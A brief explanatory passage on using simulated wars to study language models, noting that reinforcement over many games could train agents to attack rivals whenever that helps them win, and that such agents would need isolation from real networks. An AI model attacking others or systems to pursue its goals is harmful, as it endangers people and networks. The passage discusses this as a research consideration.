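A language model that loses a simulated war loses nothing outside the game, so it may behave differently from a system whose survival is at stake. Researchers could make the stakes more real by training agents over thousands of games and reinforcing the winners' behavior. That would also train the agents to attack their rivals whenever attacking helped them win, so the researchers would have to isolate them from real computer networks.
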